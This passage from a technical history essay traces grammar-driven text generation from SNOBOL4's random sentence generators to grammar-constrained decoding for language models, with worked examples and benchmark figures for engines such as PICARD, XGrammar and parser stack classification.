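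<sum> ::= <number>+<sum'>  value(sum) = value(number) + value(sum')
```

In 2+3, the inner sum has the value 3, the number before it has the value 2, and the whole has the value 5. The formulas relate the parts of a finished derivation, so they don't depend on how the parser found it. For example, a parser that tries a wrong alternative first can't count the 2 twice.

Values can also pass from the whole to its parts. For example, every statement can receive the program's list of declared arrays as an attribute. A formula attached to the rule for assignments can then check whether A is on the list, as ATEST does in Gimpel's pattern.

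Two grammars for the same language can still lead to different values for the same string. Suppose the sign is a minus and the formula subtracts. A rule of the form above groups 8-3-2 as 8-(3-2), which equals 7, while the left-recursive rule groups it as (8-3)-2, which equals 3. Both grammars accept the same strings, so checking that a string is valid cannot show which value its author intended. The grammar supplied the structure from which a program could compute a value, and in all of these systems people wrote in the meaning separately.

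## 1975: generating text from BNF by random choice

Interpreters and compilers start from a string that someone has already written. Programs can also apply a grammar in the opposite direction, to produce strings of its language. *String and List Processing in SNOBOL4* contains a random sentence generator of this kind, which Griswold modelled on a program by Gimpel. A "sentence" here is any complete string of the language. The book's example is a grammar for simple arithmetic expressions:

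```
<ADDOP>    ::= - | +
<MULOP>    ::= * | /
<VARIABLE> ::= X | Y | Z
<TERM>     ::= <VARIABLE> | (<EXP>) | <TERM><MULOP><VARIABLE>
<EXP>      ::= <TERM> | <EXP><ADDOP><TERM>
```

Translating these rules into patterns would not help, because SNOBOL4's pattern matching only analyses text that already exists. Griswold and Hanson count the lack of high-level facilities for building strings among the language's defects. John Doyle's 1975 master's thesis proposed a remedy, which, as Griswold describes it, would let a pattern build a new string while it matched an old one. The pattern could keep the text it matched, discard it (written `/P`) or add text that the subject doesn't contain (written `\S`). For example, the pattern `/'(' LIST /')'` would turn (A,C) into A,C. Such proposals went into SL5, a later language from the same group. Griswold's generator uses patterns only to read the grammar,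 and builds its sentences with a stack and a few ordinary functions.

### The stack and SELECT

The program takes its grammar as data, one BNF rule per line, so the same program works for any grammar. A last line such as `<EXP>:10` gives the goal and the number of sentences wanted. Patterns split each rule into its alternatives and each alternative into its symbols, and the program stores the result in a table. Generating a sentence then takes four steps:

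1. Make the goal the current symbol.
2. If the current symbol is a terminal, put it at the front of the sentence and go to step 4.
3. If it is a nonterminal, let the function SELECT pick one of its alternatives from the table. Put that alternative's symbols on the stack from left to right, except for the last, which becomes the new current symbol. Go back to step 2.
4. If the stack is empty, print the sentence. Otherwise take the top symbol off the stack, make it the current symbol and go back to step 2.

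Because the program always deals with the last symbol first, the sentence grows from right to left.

The book traces a run that ends in Z-(Y). Each row below shows the situation after the program has dealt with the symbol on the left:

```
symbol     SELECT returns    stack, top first     sentence
EXP        EXP ADDOP TERM    ADDOP EXP
TERM       ( EXP )           EXP ( ADDOP EXP      )
EXP        TERM              ( ADDOP EXP          )
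TERM       VARIABLE          ( ADDOP EXP          )
VARIABLE   Y                 ( ADDOP EXP          Y)
(          (not called)      ADDOP EXP            (Y)
ADDOP      -                 EXP                  -(Y)
EXP        TERM              empty                -(Y)
TERM       VARIABLE          empty                -(Y)
VARIABLE   Z                 empty                Z-(Y)
```

The program calls SELECT nine times. With the alternatives in each rule numbered from left to right, the choices are 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 3, and they determine the rest of the run. Changing the last choice to 1 gives X-(Y). Changing the first to 1 gives (Y) after five choices.

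A change of this kind can affect which sentence the program prints, but it can't make a finished sentence invalid as long as SELECT returns one of the alternatives in the table. Each call of SELECT carries out one step of a derivation from the grammar, and the program prints a sentence only when the stack holds nothing left to replace. Griswold's version picks an alternative with a pseudorandom number, but the choice could also come from a person or, as became possible much later, from a model trained on text.

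Unlike a decoder that chooses tokens, the generator also never has to check whether an unfinished string can still be completed, because it chooses whole alternatives and every nonterminal in this grammar can be expanded into a finished string.

### Sentences that never end

Some sequences of choices go on forever. In the book's example, SELECT always returns TERM for EXP and (EXP) for TERM. The goal becomes (EXP), then ((EXP)), and so on, while closing parentheses pile up in the sentence and opening ones on the stack. The program never finishes a sentence, even though every step follows the grammar.

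If the choices are random, this particular loop is bound to stop sooner or later, since each round has a probability of only 1/6. That isn't true of every grammar. Gimpel discusses this one:

```
<S> ::= A | <S>A<S> | <S>B<S>
```

Two of the three alternatives replace one S with two. Let P be the probability that an S ever finishes. With equal chances, it finishes immediately one time in three, and otherwise both of the new S's have to finish:

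```
P = 1/3 + (2/3) × P × P
```

The equation has two solutions, 1/2 and 1, and the correct one is 1/2, so half of all attempts never finish. In practice the program would eventually run out of memory, though Gimpel notes that storage can grow so slowly that the program seems stuck in a loop.

Doubling the weight of the alternative A changes the equation to P = 1/2 + (1/2) × P × P, whose only solution is 1. The program is now certain to finish, although the language is the same as before. Termination therefore depends on how SELECT chooses, whereas the validity of a finished sentence doesn't. (Modern decoders have a related problem when an output reaches its length limit.)

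### Unrepresentative samples

Griswold wanted the generator to show what a language is like. Random choice was meant to produce a more representative sample than listing all the sentences one after another, which would be of little use because infinitely many of them look like X, (X), ((X)) and so on.

Equal chances don't achieve this. To produce X, SELECT has to return TERM for EXP (probability 1/2), VARIABLE for TERM (1/3) and X for VARIABLE (1/3), so X has a probability of 1/18. The same calculation gives 1/648 for X+Y and 1/3,888 for Z-(Y). One sentence in six is a single letter, about half have no more than 11 characters, and about 6% have more than 1,000. Like Gimpel's weighted example, the arithmetic grammar is on the borderline where a sentence is certain to finish but the average length is infinite.

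Exercise 7.10 in Griswold's book asks readers to add weights, and suggests that anyone who doesn't see the need should try generating ten expressions. Such a run has almost an even chance of including one with more than 1,000 characters. The simplest solution in the book is to repeat an alternative:

```
<EXP> ::= <TERM> | <TERM> | <TERM> | <EXP><ADDOP><TERM>
```

SELECT now returns TERM three times out of four, and the average length falls from infinity to 11 characters. The rule still describes the same strings, so the grammar doesn't determine which weights are right. A programmer who wanted the sample to resemble the expressions people write would have to count how often each alternative appears in them.

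### From valid to meaningful

Gimpel's generator, RSENTENCE, can produce test data for compilers, a use for which valid form is nearly all that matters. An early version found bugs in SNOBOL4 itself. Meaningful English sentences are harder to generate. Exercise 7.12 asks readers to write a small English grammar, with nouns such as "hatbox", "ballpark" and "dirigible", run the generator on it, and then try changing the grammar to get "a large percentage of 'meaningful' sentences".

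The exercise includes the caveat that a sentence can follow the grammar and still make no sense. It leaves the reader to judge which sentences are meaningful, since the program has no test for meaning. Suppose the grammar allows any of the nouns "box", "hatbox", "ballpark" and "dirigible" on either side of the verb "contains". "The hatbox contains the dirigible" is then as valid as "The ballpark contains the hatbox". An author can reduce the nonsense by dividing the nouns into large and small things and allowing only large things to contain small ones. This cuts the 16 possible sentences to four plausible ones, but it also removes some sensible sentences, such as "The box contains the hatbox". The improvement comes from the author's knowledge of sizes, which is now part of the grammar.

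Gimpel's poetry generator, RPOEM, works this way. Its grammar separates general nouns, specific things and properties, and allows a property of a thing but not a thing of a property. One of its poems begins "A lustful twig can twiddle up the tenderness of a spoon". Gimpel says computer poetry is popular because readers are used to poets breaking the rules of sense, so they take the odd combinations for metaphor.

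Readers don't make the same allowance for prose. Gimpel describes an experiment, published by Mendoza in 1968, that weighted combinations of nouns and verbs so that a squirrel was more likely to munch than to swim. The individual sentences made sense but had little to do with each other, and Mendoza's children complained that the stories never got anywhere. Mendoza also tried passing off generated sentences as answers in a chemistry examination. The teacher took them for a student's work and stormed into the director's office to ask why the college had admitted this man.

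Gimpel's own story generator, RSTORY, keeps the plot outside the grammar. It has a list of 18 relations, such as "water drown" and "drink water", that specify what can act on what. In the sample story, an old lady's cat refuses to jump over a ditch. She asks water to drown the cat, a man to drink the water, a lion to eat the man, smoke to suffocate the lion and a girl to disperse the smoke, and the girl agrees. Ordinary SNOBOL4 code builds this chain by looking for something that can act on whoever refused last, while RSENTENCE supplies the wording in between. The story is coherent, but only within narrow limits. The main character is always female because the program can't choose between "he" and "she". An author also couldn't simply combine the vocabularies of several settings, because the result might be a cowboy who drives a spaceship past a pterodactyl.

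### Choices taken from a sample of text

All these programs choose among alternatives using weights that an author wrote. Another generator in Gimpel's chapter, RWORD, has no grammar and takes its frequencies from a sample of text. It builds a word one character at a time by looking at the last few characters, finding where they occur in the sample, and copying the character that comes next. From a list of 700 surnames, it produced strings like "Rnztn" when it ignored the preceding characters and names like "Repsherty" when it used the last three.

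One of Gimpel's exercises combines this method with a strict rule. The task is to turn a telephone number into a string of letters that dials the same number and looks something like English. For 233-6874, one answer is BEDMUSH. Each digit in this number has three letters on the dial, and Gimpel suggests choosing likely ones with RCHAR, the function that picks the next character for RWORD. A program could, for example, call RCHAR repeatedly until it returned one of the three. Every finished string would then dial the right number, even if the sample represented English badly. But if none of the three letters ever followed the preceding ones in the sample, the program would never get past that position.

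## 2017–2023: a learned model chooses and a grammar masks

Griswold's sentence generator used a pseudorandom number to choose among alternatives. *Grammar Variational Autoencoder* (Kusner, Paige and Hernández-Lobato, 2017) used a trained neural network instead, with the aim of finding formulas that fit a set of data and molecules with properties useful in a drug.

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns an example, such as a molecule written as a string, into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns a list of numbers back into a string. A search program can adjust the numbers gradually, which it can't do with the string, and then decode the result. An existing system of this kind wrote molecules one character at a time and sometimes produced strings that didn't describe any molecule.

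### Choosing among grammar rules

Kusner and colleagues' decoder produces a sequence of grammar rules instead of characters. For each step, the network gives every rule a score. A stack holds the nonterminals that still need replacing, much as in Griswold's generator, and the decoder removes the top one. It gives probability zero to every rule that doesn't have this nonterminal on its left-hand side, rescales the other probabilities to sum to one, and samples a rule from them. It then puts the nonterminals from the rule's right-hand side on the stack with the leftmost on top, so the text grows from left to right.

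The process stops when the stack is empty or the decoder reaches its maximum number of steps. Kusner and colleagues relate this process to pushdown automata, abstract machines with a single stack that recognise exactly the languages that context-free grammars describe.

The decoder excludes rules with a mask, a list that marks each rule as allowed or forbidden. Each nonterminal has one fixed mask. In the list grammar, which has nine rules, the mask for element allows four, and the masks for member and list allow two each. The mask for ntuple allows only one, so the network's scores make no difference when ntuple is on top of the stack. Unlike a language model, this network computes the scores for all steps before the decoder chooses its first rule, so only the stack carries information about earlier choices.

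In the first test, a search program looked for a formula matching data generated from 1/3 + x + sin(x·x). With the grammar, 99% of the formulas it tried were valid, against 86% for the character-based system. The other 1% had reached the maximum number of steps with nonterminals left on the stack. The best formula found with the grammar, x/1 + sin(3) + sin(x·x), differs from the target only by a constant of about 0.19, while the best from the character-based system was a straight line.

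In the test on molecules, only 31% of the strings were valid with the grammar and 17% without it. The paper's abstract calls the outputs "always valid", but this is true only of finished outputs, and only in the sense that they follow the grammar. The grammar lets an oxygen atom bond to three others, which is chemically impossible. It also can't ensure that the digit marking the start of a ring in the notation appears again where the ring closes. Both conditions are matters of form, since they could in principle be checked from the string, but the grammar doesn't include them.

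### Moving the mask to tokens

A pretrained language model scores tokens, and its vocabulary has no entries for grammar rules. Researchers who wanted valid output in a formal language therefore often built decoders with their own architecture or vocabulary, which lost some advantages of a general pretrained model. Others generated output without constraints and discarded invalid results, but needed many candidates for each answer.

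In *PICARD*, Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) kept an ordinary model and checked its tokens during generation. The model translated questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They used versions of T5, a family of pretrained models from Google, and trained them further on 7,000 questions with correct queries. This training does not use PICARD.

PICARD works with beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, it takes each candidate's most probable next tokens (the top two in the main experiments) and passes them to an incremental parser, which accepts its input piece by piece. According to the project documentation from ServiceNow, the company behind the software, the parser returns a function that can resume parsing from the same point when more text arrives. If a token makes parsing fail, PICARD sets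 that token's score to minus infinity. It also discards all lower-ranked tokens without checking them.

Some of PICARD's checks go beyond a fixed grammar because its parser also has a list of the tables and columns in the database. For one test question about people's cell phone numbers, the model without PICARD generated the column name `cell_phone`. PICARD rejected that name because the column was actually called `cell_number`. Other checks depend on later parts of the query. For example, when a query begins `select maker, model`, PICARD can't check whether both columns belong to the chosen table until the model has generated the table's name.

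The largest model, T5-3B, produced queries that failed to run on 12% of the development questions in Spider, a collection of questions about many databases. PICARD reduced this to 2%. In the remaining cases, beam search found no valid query, which can happen when the decoder considers only two tokens per candidate. The share of queries that returned the right result rose by about five percentage points, from 74.4% to 79.3%, while failures fell by ten, so many of the repaired queries ran but gave a wrong answer.

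Checking during generation worked much better than checking only finished candidates, unless the beam was large. Rejecting a wrong token early frees its place in the beam for another candidate. PICARD slowed generation moderately, from an average of 2.5 seconds per query to 3.1.

These figures are dated, but constraints can still help on the same task. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports tests on Spider's 1,034 development questions with an SQL grammar and greedy decoding. Every model tested got more queries right with the grammar than without it.

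### Writing a grammar instead of training a model

PICARD needed a parser written for SQL and a model trained for the task. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) proposed a more general method, in which the user supplies a grammar and includes a few examples in the prompt, and a general incremental parser determines which tokens are allowed. The experiments tested Meta's LLaMA models, released in 2023, on three tasks.

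The first task was to extract facts from a text as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object. All names had to come from Wikidata, a public database, and the grammar listed 2.7 million entities and 888 relations. The second was to decide which entity a phrase refers to, for example that "DC" in a sentence about electricity means "Direct current". The third was constituency parsing, or dividing a sentence into nested, labelled phrases. The scores below are for the largest LLaMA model tested, which has 33 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items the model returned.

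| Task | Measure | No grammar | Same grammar for all inputs | Grammar built for each input | Best trained system listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | F1 | 17.5 | 36.0 | not used | 34.8 |
| Identifying entities | accuracy, % | 54.1 | 68.2 | 80.3 | 89.4 |
| Parsing sentences | F1 | 42.9 | 47.1 | 54.6 | 95.7 |

The fifth column shows the effect of what the paper calls input-dependent grammars. For entities, a program writes a new grammar for each question. This grammar allows only the candidates for the phrase in that question, instead of all 470,000 names in the catalogue. The dataset supplies these candidates, so much of the improvement comes from outside information added through the grammar. For parsing, the grammar fixes the words of the sentence in order, and the model chooses only the brackets and labels.

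Parsing is also the clearest example of output that can be valid but wrong. Without a grammar, 64.2% of LLaMA's trees were valid. A grammar built for each sentence raised that to 100%, but the F1 score was only 54.6. The trained systems scored above 90, even though they were tested on sentences of every length and LLaMA only on the shorter ones.

Strict grammars also had an unexpected side effect in the fact-extraction task, where LLaMA's top-ranked answer in beam search was always the empty one. The grammar allowed an empty answer because some texts contain no facts to extract. For example, the end marker might have a probability of 0.05 at the first step, and the bracket that opens a triplet 0.6. If 20 more tokens follow the bracket, each with a probability of 0.8, the full answer has a probability of about 0.007 and ranks below the empty one. The format was unfamiliar to the model, so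 even a correct answer could get a low probability. Adjusting the scores to favour longer answers solved the problem.

A more recent approach trains the model for the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and needs no examples of correct outputs. The reward depends on how probable the output is given the input and on how well a second, unchanged model could reconstruct the input from the output. On three tasks, this training improved greedy decoding under a grammar by an average of 9.8 points. The training does not change the grammar, so the improvement comes entirely from better choices among valid outputs.

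In 2023 grammar-constrained decoding worked only with models whose users could access the probabilities of all tokens at each step. Services such as OpenAI's did not provide this access, so their customers had to wait for the companies to offer constrained decoding themselves.

### What the mask allows

When the model chooses tokens instead of rules, a fixed mask for each nonterminal, as in the 2017 system, is no longer enough. A token may end in the middle of a rule or cover parts of several, so the decoder needs a condition on the text itself.

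Let L be the language of the grammar and u the text so far. The text u is a completable prefix if some string v, which may be empty, makes uv a string in L. The mask then follows two rules:

```
allow token t after u      if u followed by t is a completable prefix
allow the end marker       if u is already in L
```

If m_k is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked softmax gives token k the probability

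```
q(k) = m_k exp(z_k) / (m_1 exp(z_1) + ... + m_V exp(z_V))
```

where z_k is again the token's logit and V the size of the vocabulary. Kusner and colleagues used the same formula with grammar rules instead of tokens.

The empty text is a completable prefix as long as L contains at least one string, and each allowed token turns a completable prefix into another completable prefix. The decoder can pick the end marker only if the text so far is in L, so every finished output is valid.

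A similar argument shows that the decoder always has an allowed token if every terminal is also a token of its own. If u is completable, either u is in L and the mask allows the end marker, or some non-empty string v completes u and the mask allows the first character of v. Sampling can still produce any string in L, because every prefix of that string is completable and the softmax gives every allowed token some probability. PICARD lacks both properties because it checks only a few tokens at each step.

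As with Griswold's generator, none of this ensures that an output will finish. *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantee as covering neither termination nor the meaning of the output.

### One step with the list grammar

Suppose the text so far is `(A` and the vocabulary consists of four tokens and the end marker. The logits are invented:

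| Token | Text afterwards | Allowed? | Logit | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | `(A,` | yes, `B)` would complete it | 1 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| `)` | `(A)` | yes, it is complete | 2 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| `,B` | `(A,B` | yes, `)` would complete it | 1 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| `))` | `(A))` | no | 3 | 0.59 | 0 |
| end marker | `(A` | no | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The most probable token, `))`, begins with a valid character, but its second parenthesis has no opening one to match. The mask can't keep half a token, so it forbids the whole of it. The exponentials of the three remaining logits are 2.72, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 12.83, gives the last column. The closing parenthesis is still 2.7 times as probable as the comma, as it was before masking. (The probabilities of complete outputs don't keep their proportions in this way.)

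If the text so far were `((A`, the mask would allow `))` because `((A))` is a valid ntuple. The decoder therefore has to track how many parentheses are open, rather than check only the last character or two. Nesting can be arbitrarily deep, so there is no limit to how much memory this may take.

### Differences from a SNOBOL4 match

SNOBOL4's matcher can use the same grammar, but it works under easier conditions:

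| | SNOBOL4 matcher | Token mask |
|---|---|---|
| Text | a finished string | a prefix that is still growing |
| Result | match or failure | a list of allowed next tokens |
| Alternatives | tries them one at a time | considers all that fit the prefix |
| Wrong choices | backtracks and tries again | must exclude them beforehand |
| Order of alternatives | can affect what matches | has no effect |

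The matcher can safely try the single-member alternative for a list first, because it can go back and try the longer one if that fails. A mask that followed only the first alternative would allow nothing but `)` after `(A`. All its finished outputs would be valid, but the decoder could never write `(A,C)`. To avoid excluding valid strings, the mask has to allow every continuation from every alternative that is still possible.

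Allowing too much is just as harmful. If the mask let `))` through, no later token could repair the text, and the decoder usually can't take a token back once the model has continued from it. Beam search, however, can drop a failed candidate and continue with another. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks a token after the model proposes it and tries a different one if the check fails. IterGen, a 2025 system listed in the references of *TreeCoder* (2025), generates with backtracking. But going back takes more computation for a model than for a SNOBOL4 program, since the model has to compute new scores for the replacement text.

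### Earley's parser

Jay Earley described a way to follow all alternatives together in *An efficient context-free parsing algorithm* (1970). The parser reads a string once from left to right and keeps a set of items for each position. An item is a grammar rule with a dot that shows how much of the rule the parser has matched, together with the position where that match began.

Three operations fill the sets:

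- **Predict:** if a dot stands before a nonterminal, add all the rules for that nonterminal, with the dot at the beginning.
- **Scan:** if a dot stands before the next character of the text, move it past that character and put the new item in the next set.
- **Complete:** if a dot has reached the end of a rule, find the items that were waiting for its nonterminal at the position where the match began, and move their dots past it.

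After `(A`, the set for the list grammar contains five items:

```
<element> ::= A •                    began at 1
<member>  ::= <element> •            began at 1
<list>    ::= <member> •             began at 1
<list>    ::= <member> • ,<list>     began at 1
<ntuple>  ::= ( <list> • )           began at 0
```

Scanning A produces the first item, and Complete produces the other four. The third and fourth are the two alternatives for a list. The SNOBOL4 matcher had to try them one after the other, but here they share a single reading of the A. In the last two items the dot stands before a terminal, so only a comma or a closing parenthesis can come next.

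The decoder tests a longer token by running the parser on its characters one by one. For `,B`, both scans succeed. For `))`, the first parenthesis completes the ntuple that began at 0, leaving no item that can accept the second. The decoder can also allow the end marker once an ntuple that began at 0 is complete.

Left recursion, which sent SNOBOL4's matcher into a loop, causes no difficulty. The rule for lists is left-recursive because its first alternative is a list followed by a comma and a member. After the opening parenthesis, Predict adds both of the rule's alternatives to the set. The first begins with a list, so Predict looks up the rule for lists again. Both alternatives are already in the set with the same starting position, and a set doesn't hold the same item twice, so Predict adds nothing and the parser moves on. Unlike quickscan, this method doesn't depend on a guess about how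 many characters a component will match.

One further condition applies when the items serve as a mask. Suppose an author adds a nonterminal for ranges and makes it an alternative for member, but gives it only this rule:

```
<range> ::= <element>-<range>
```

After `(A`, the parser would now accept a hyphen, although a range can never be completed. Hua, Su and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* by leaving out rules that can't lead to a finished string. They also name two current decoding engines based on Earley's method, Formatron and llguidance.

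According to Earley's abstract, the parser's running time grows at most with the cube of the string's length. For unambiguous grammars, in which every string has only one derivation structure, it grows at most with the square, and for a large class of grammars it grows in proportion to the length. Lang's *Parsing Incomplete Sentences* presented a variation of Earley's method in 1988 that parses sentences with missing parts of unknown length. A completable prefix is the special case in which only the end is missing.

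### Equivalent grammars give identical masks

The left-recursive rule changes the items, but not the characters that can follow `(A`. Alpay and Senturk prove more generally that two grammars for the same language allow exactly the same tokens after every prefix. This is because the mask depends only on whether a text can be completed to a string in L, not on the rules that describe L. With the same model and sampling method, the outputs therefore have the same distribution.

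The order of alternatives and the form of recursion in a grammar do not affect an exact mask, so whoever writes the grammar can order the alternatives freely and use the form of recursion that is easiest to read. In SNOBOL4 patterns, both can change the result of a match.

The choice of grammar can still affect speed. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars for all strings of the letters a and b. One adds a letter at a time, and the work per token stays constant. The other builds each string by joining two shorter ones. A parser can do this in many ways, and if it records all of them, the work per token grows with the square of the string's length. Both grammars produce the same masks, which never forbid either letter.

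The theorem also limits what a grammar can convey. The two grammars that group 8-3-2 differently give it different values, but they are interchangeable as masks. The decoder uses only the set of valid strings, so the choice of grouping has no influence on what the model writes.

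## 2023–2026: making the mask exact, fast and able to finish

Computing a mask means deciding, at every step, whether the grammar allows each token in the vocabulary. The simplest method is to append each token to the text and check the result with a parser. In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) timed this method at 66 milliseconds per step, using a JSON grammar and the 128,000 tokens of Meta's Llama 3.1. In a separate test on other hardware, the model itself took about 6 milliseconds per token, so a decoder using this method would spend most of its time checking the grammar.

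Tokens and grammars also divide text differently. Grammars for programming languages usually treat a whole word, such as a keyword or a number, as one terminal. A lexer groups the characters into these words before the parser reads them. A token can stop in the middle of a word, or contain the end of one word and the beginning of the next. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) regard this misalignment as the main reason constrained decoders are complicated to build.

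The main solutions all do part of the checking before generation starts. They differ in how much they can check in advance and how long that takes.

### An index for patterns without nesting

*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) begins with regular expressions, which describe patterns without unlimited nesting. A program can turn a regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine that reads text one character at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state alone determines which characters may come next.

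Their example is a pattern for decimal numbers, in which the digits and the point are all optional, with a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. The allowed tokens are:

| State | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing written yet | `.`, `42`, `.2`, `1` |
| Digits, no point | `.`, `42`, `.2`, `1` |
| Just after the point | `42`, `1` |
| Digits after the point | `42`, `1` |

A program builds this index before generation. It runs the automaton on every token from every state, and lists the token under each state from which the automaton can read all its characters. During generation, the decoder tracks the current state and looks up its list. The average lookup time doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. A token can end halfway through a number, because the automaton can resume from any state.

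Willard and Louf released the method in a software library called Outlines. In one demonstration, they asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, it answered that he was born near Paris in about 1895. With a pattern that allowed only 19 followed by two digits, it answered 1952, but the correct year is 1928.

A finite automaton can't handle the list grammar, because its fixed set of states can't count arbitrarily many open parentheses. A grammar's author could limit the nesting depth, which is already fixed in many JSON schemas. For unlimited nesting, Willard and Louf described an extension to parsers with a stack. But in tests by Park and colleagues on grammars for Go, Java and Python, Outlines checked every token during generation and took about 13 seconds per token with Llama 3's vocabulary.

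### Deciding most tokens in advance

A stack can grow without limit, so no program can prepare a list of allowed tokens for every possible stack. XGrammar checks most tokens using only the top of the stack, which holds the current position in the current rule. This works if a token stays within that rule or enters other rules from it. The rest of the stack matters only if the token finishes the rule and continues in whichever rule referred to it.

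Suppose the rules for elements, members and lists are folded into the rule for ntuples, as XGrammar does with small rules. After `(A` and after `((A`, the position is then the same, just behind a member, and these tokens could come next:

| Token | When XGrammar decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `,B` | in advance | allowed |
| `)` | in advance | allowed |
| `and` | in advance | forbidden |
| `))` | during generation | allowed if at least two parentheses are open |
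| `)and` | in advance | forbidden |

The program can reject the token `)and` without knowing the stack. Its parenthesis finishes the ntuple, and only a comma or another closing parenthesis can follow a nested ntuple, wherever it appears.

With the JSON grammar and Llama 3.1, XGrammar initially had to check 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens during generation. Looking at what can follow each rule reduced this to 120. To check them quickly, XGrammar keeps all its stacks in one tree, where they share their lower parts, so it can return to an earlier state by moving a pointer. After checking the token "read", for example, it can go on to "ready" without processing the first four letters again.

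The same tree holds several stacks if more than one rule fits the text so far. XGrammar then computes a mask for each stack and allows every token that at least one mask allows.

Together, these changes reduced the time per mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018. Most of the gain came from checking tokens against the grammar in advance. Dong and colleagues also hid much of the remaining delay by computing the mask on the CPU while the GPU computed the logits, which is possible because both depend only on the earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 took 6.3 milliseconds per token both with the JSON grammar and without a constraint.

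### Matching tokens to words

XGrammar works on single characters (strictly, bytes) and needs no lexer. Park and colleagues kept the lexer and worked out in advance which words each token can help to form. Their example has two kinds of word. A B-word is an `a` followed by one or more `b`s, and a C-word is an `a` followed by one or more `c`s. The grammar requires the two kinds to alternate, starting with a B-word. Suppose the text so far is `ab`, a B-word that may or may not continue:

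| Next token | Possible words, including the current one | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| `b` | B | yes |
| `c` | none | no |
| `a` | BB or BC | yes, because the new word can become a C-word |
| `ab` | BB | no |
| `ac` | BC | yes |
| `aba` | BBB or BBC | no |

Their tool, GreatGramma, prepares the middle column for every token and every lexer state. During generation the parser checks only the sequences of words, which leaves far fewer cases because many tokens lead to the same sequence. GreatGramma also applies XGrammar's idea to these sequences, checking many of them in advance.

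An older tool, SynCode, prepares all sequences of words up to a fixed length, including those that no token can produce. With Llama 3's vocabulary, SynCode took 37 to 46 minutes to prepare the grammars for Go, Java and Python, while GreatGramma took two to three minutes. GreatGramma then took 21 to 30 milliseconds per mask, a large improvement on 13 seconds but still several times as long as a moderately sized model needs to generate a token.

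### Sorting stacks into classes

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, published in August 2026, removes the remaining checks during generation. Its central result is that, for any one token, a finite automaton can read the parser's stack and decide whether the token is allowed. Although there are infinitely many stacks, the vocabulary is finite and requires only finitely many distinctions between them.

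The list grammar shows why. Suppose the only tokens that can follow a member are `,`, `)`, `))` and `)))`. Then there are only three possible masks:

| Open parentheses | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| one | `,` `)` |
| two | `,` `)` `))` |
| three or more | `,` `)` `))` `)))` |

The method builds an automaton for each token, merges these into one, and stores a precomputed mask for every class of stacks. A stack with 50 open parentheses, for example, is in the same class as one with three. During generation, the decoder runs the merged automaton over the stack once and looks up the mask.

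The paper compares this method with four other engines, using Llama 3's vocabulary and a single processor thread. The average times per mask, in microseconds (thousandths of a millisecond), were:

| Engine | Java | SQL | JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatron | 393,540 | 303,974 | failed |
| XGrammar | 309,514 | 324,664 | 26,258 |
| GreatGramma | 21,403 | 20,955 | 8,556 |
| llguidance | 1,352 | 826 | 73 |
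| Parser stack classification | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The new method is hundreds of times faster than llguidance on the programming languages and about 30 times faster on JSON. The XGrammar figures should be read with some caution, because Dong and colleagues measured less than 40 microseconds per mask for JSON schemas, against 26,258 here. The two papers used different grammars, hardware and versions of the engine, so such comparisons evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

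For JSON, the gain over llguidance also makes little difference to a single user, since 73 microseconds is about 1% of the time a model like Llama 3.1 takes to generate a token. The gain matters more when a server generates many texts at once, because the texts share the model's computation but each needs its own mask.

The method requires a long preparation. For Llama 3, this took 28 seconds for an average JSON schema, eight minutes for Java, and 78 minutes and 255 gigabytes of memory for SQL. Whoever publishes a model could do this once for common languages and share the result. For a new schema and a small model, the method becomes faster than llguidance, including preparation time, after about 25 seconds of generation. The method also requires a deterministic grammar, in which the parser has only one possible action at each point. Most programming languages and JSON schemas have such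 a grammar.

In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prepared the grammar with less computation by grouping tokens instead of stacks. In the list grammar, the letters A to D are interchangeable, so the result of checking one holds for all four. In the same way, their program sorted Llama 3's 128,256 tokens into about 255 groups for a typical JSON schema and 3,095 for C++, in less than two seconds. An engine then has to check only one token per group. They combined the method with the engine described in *XGrammar-2* (2026), which on its own made generation two to nine times slower with complex grammars. When the model generated many texts at once, grouping the tokens made generation up to 75 times faster. *Gram2Token*, presented at ICML 2026, also groups tokens that behave alike, and stores the results of the checks in tables on the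 graphics processor.

A constraint can even save time. On schemas for function calls, *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured 15.4 milliseconds per token for a model without a constraint and 6.4 with the Guidance engine. Where the schema leaves only one way to continue, Guidance can add the text without running the model. For instance, an answer in the list grammar has to begin with an opening parenthesis, so the model isn't needed to choose it.

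### Equivalent grammars with different costs

Two grammars for the same language produce identical masks, but an engine may need much more work for one than for the other. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars for strings of `a`s followed by equally many `b`s, where `""` stands for the empty string:

```
First grammar:    <S> ::= a<S>b | ""

Second grammar:   <S> ::= a<T>b | ""
                  <T> ::= a<T>b | ""
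```

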